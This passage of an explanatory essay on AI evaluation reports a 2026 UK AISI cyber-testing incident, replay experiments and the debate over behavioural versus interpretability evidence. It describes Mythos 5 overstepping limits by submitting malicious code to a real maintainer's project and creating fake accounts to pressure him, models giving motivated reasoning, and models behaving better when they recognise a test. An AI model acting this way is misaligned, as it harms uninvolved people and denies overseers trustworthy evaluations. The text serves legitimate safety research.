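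In July 2026, an accident provided a more direct comparison. UK AISI was running an exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Across all models, UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, a team that ran it five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

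One explanation is that the model attacked because it took its target for a simulation. UK AISI tested this in replays, which it published in October and summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. In long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the target. A simulator produced the outside world's responses, so no action reached the internet.

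After about four additions giving facts about the target, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the target was a simulation, the additions should have lowered the attack rate, provided that the model accepted them. It may not have accepted them, because the replays were simulations and could have looked like simulations. This objection doesn't apply to the original incident, where the target was real.

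The direct questions worked somewhat like a probe, showing that the model could infer the harm from the information it had, although that information did not control its actions. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in conditions where they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

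The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to their behaviour either. Depending on the model, it mentioned possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they interpret this as evidence of motivated reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute cautioned that written reasoning alone can't establish what caused the actions and that the experiments covered only cybersecurity.

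Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked in these replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of the simulation. The same replay could therefore make one model look more dangerous than it is and another look safer than it is. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

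The replays also leave it unclear how widespread the problem is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Those rates are much lower than UK AISI's comparison would suggest, so the results probably depend heavily on which models are tested and where the replay starts.

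Decoding could help with this cue in particular, because a probe for "this is a test" might detect recognition that the model never puts into words. Researchers could then discount the tests that the model passed while recognizing them as tests. They could also edit the activations to suppress the recognition and see whether the model still behaves well. Both ideas need a probe that detects recognition itself rather than one of the many other differences between tests and real use.

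### The dispute over behavioural and internal evidence

Some researchers conclude that behaviour alone can't reveal an AI system's goals. A capable system with a bad goal would have reason to behave well whenever it expected someone to check, so it would look like a good system in every test it recognised. They argue that the system would find it much harder to fake the computation that produces its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues support the first part of this argument by showing that, without some assumption about what an agent is maximising, its past behaviour doesn't constrain what it will do in new conditions.

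Internal methods aren't necessarily reliable either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has given up on the field's most ambitious aim. According to Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with him, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Such doubts are reasonable because current tools account for only part of a network's activity, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed the place where it occurs. A network may also contain many small rules for special cases, which no short explanation would cover. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off one component of a network, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. An intervention that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the component had no role.

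In 2025, a UK AISI report objected that many behavioural tests for scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers' wishes, rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions. According to Transformer, researchers who build such tests reply that extreme examples help to identify real dangers, even if they don't prove that a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers can correct the missing controls, for instance with matched pairs and predictions written down in advance, but better controls would not solve the problem of a model that recognises the test.

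The weight each side's argument deserves depends on the policy. The left/right robot almost certainly cannot recognise a test, so its behaviour in the crossed cells is good evidence of what it would do in a similar room. A pass is weaker evidence for a language model that often remarks that it may be in an evaluation, and even an unreliable method of decoding its internal representations could add some evidence.

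### Where no crossed test is possible

Sometimes researchers can't build a crossed test, and decoding is the main evidence left. The situation may be too dangerous to stage. For example, nobody would give a model real control over a power grid to find out whether the model would misuse it, and a simulated grid may look like a test. Or, after an accident, investigators may have recordings of the policy's activations but be unable to recreate the situation in which it acted.

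The hardest case is when nobody knows the right action. Suppose a model is trained by rewarding answers that experts approve of. On nearly every question experts can check, the true answer is also the one that convinces them. A crossed test needs questions where the two differ and the researchers know which answer is true. Nobody can score such a test on questions that no expert can settle.

A probe for truth would be valuable on questions that no expert can settle, but researchers would have to train it on questions with known answers. They could partly break the correlation between truth and expert opinion by including questions that experts used to get wrong. The probe would still have to detect truth in questions harder than any it was trained on, and probes often fail on unfamiliar data. If it gave the right result on 300 questions that experts had once got wrong, its error rate on questions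 of that kind would probably be below 1%, but that result would set no limit on its error rate on the unsettled questions.
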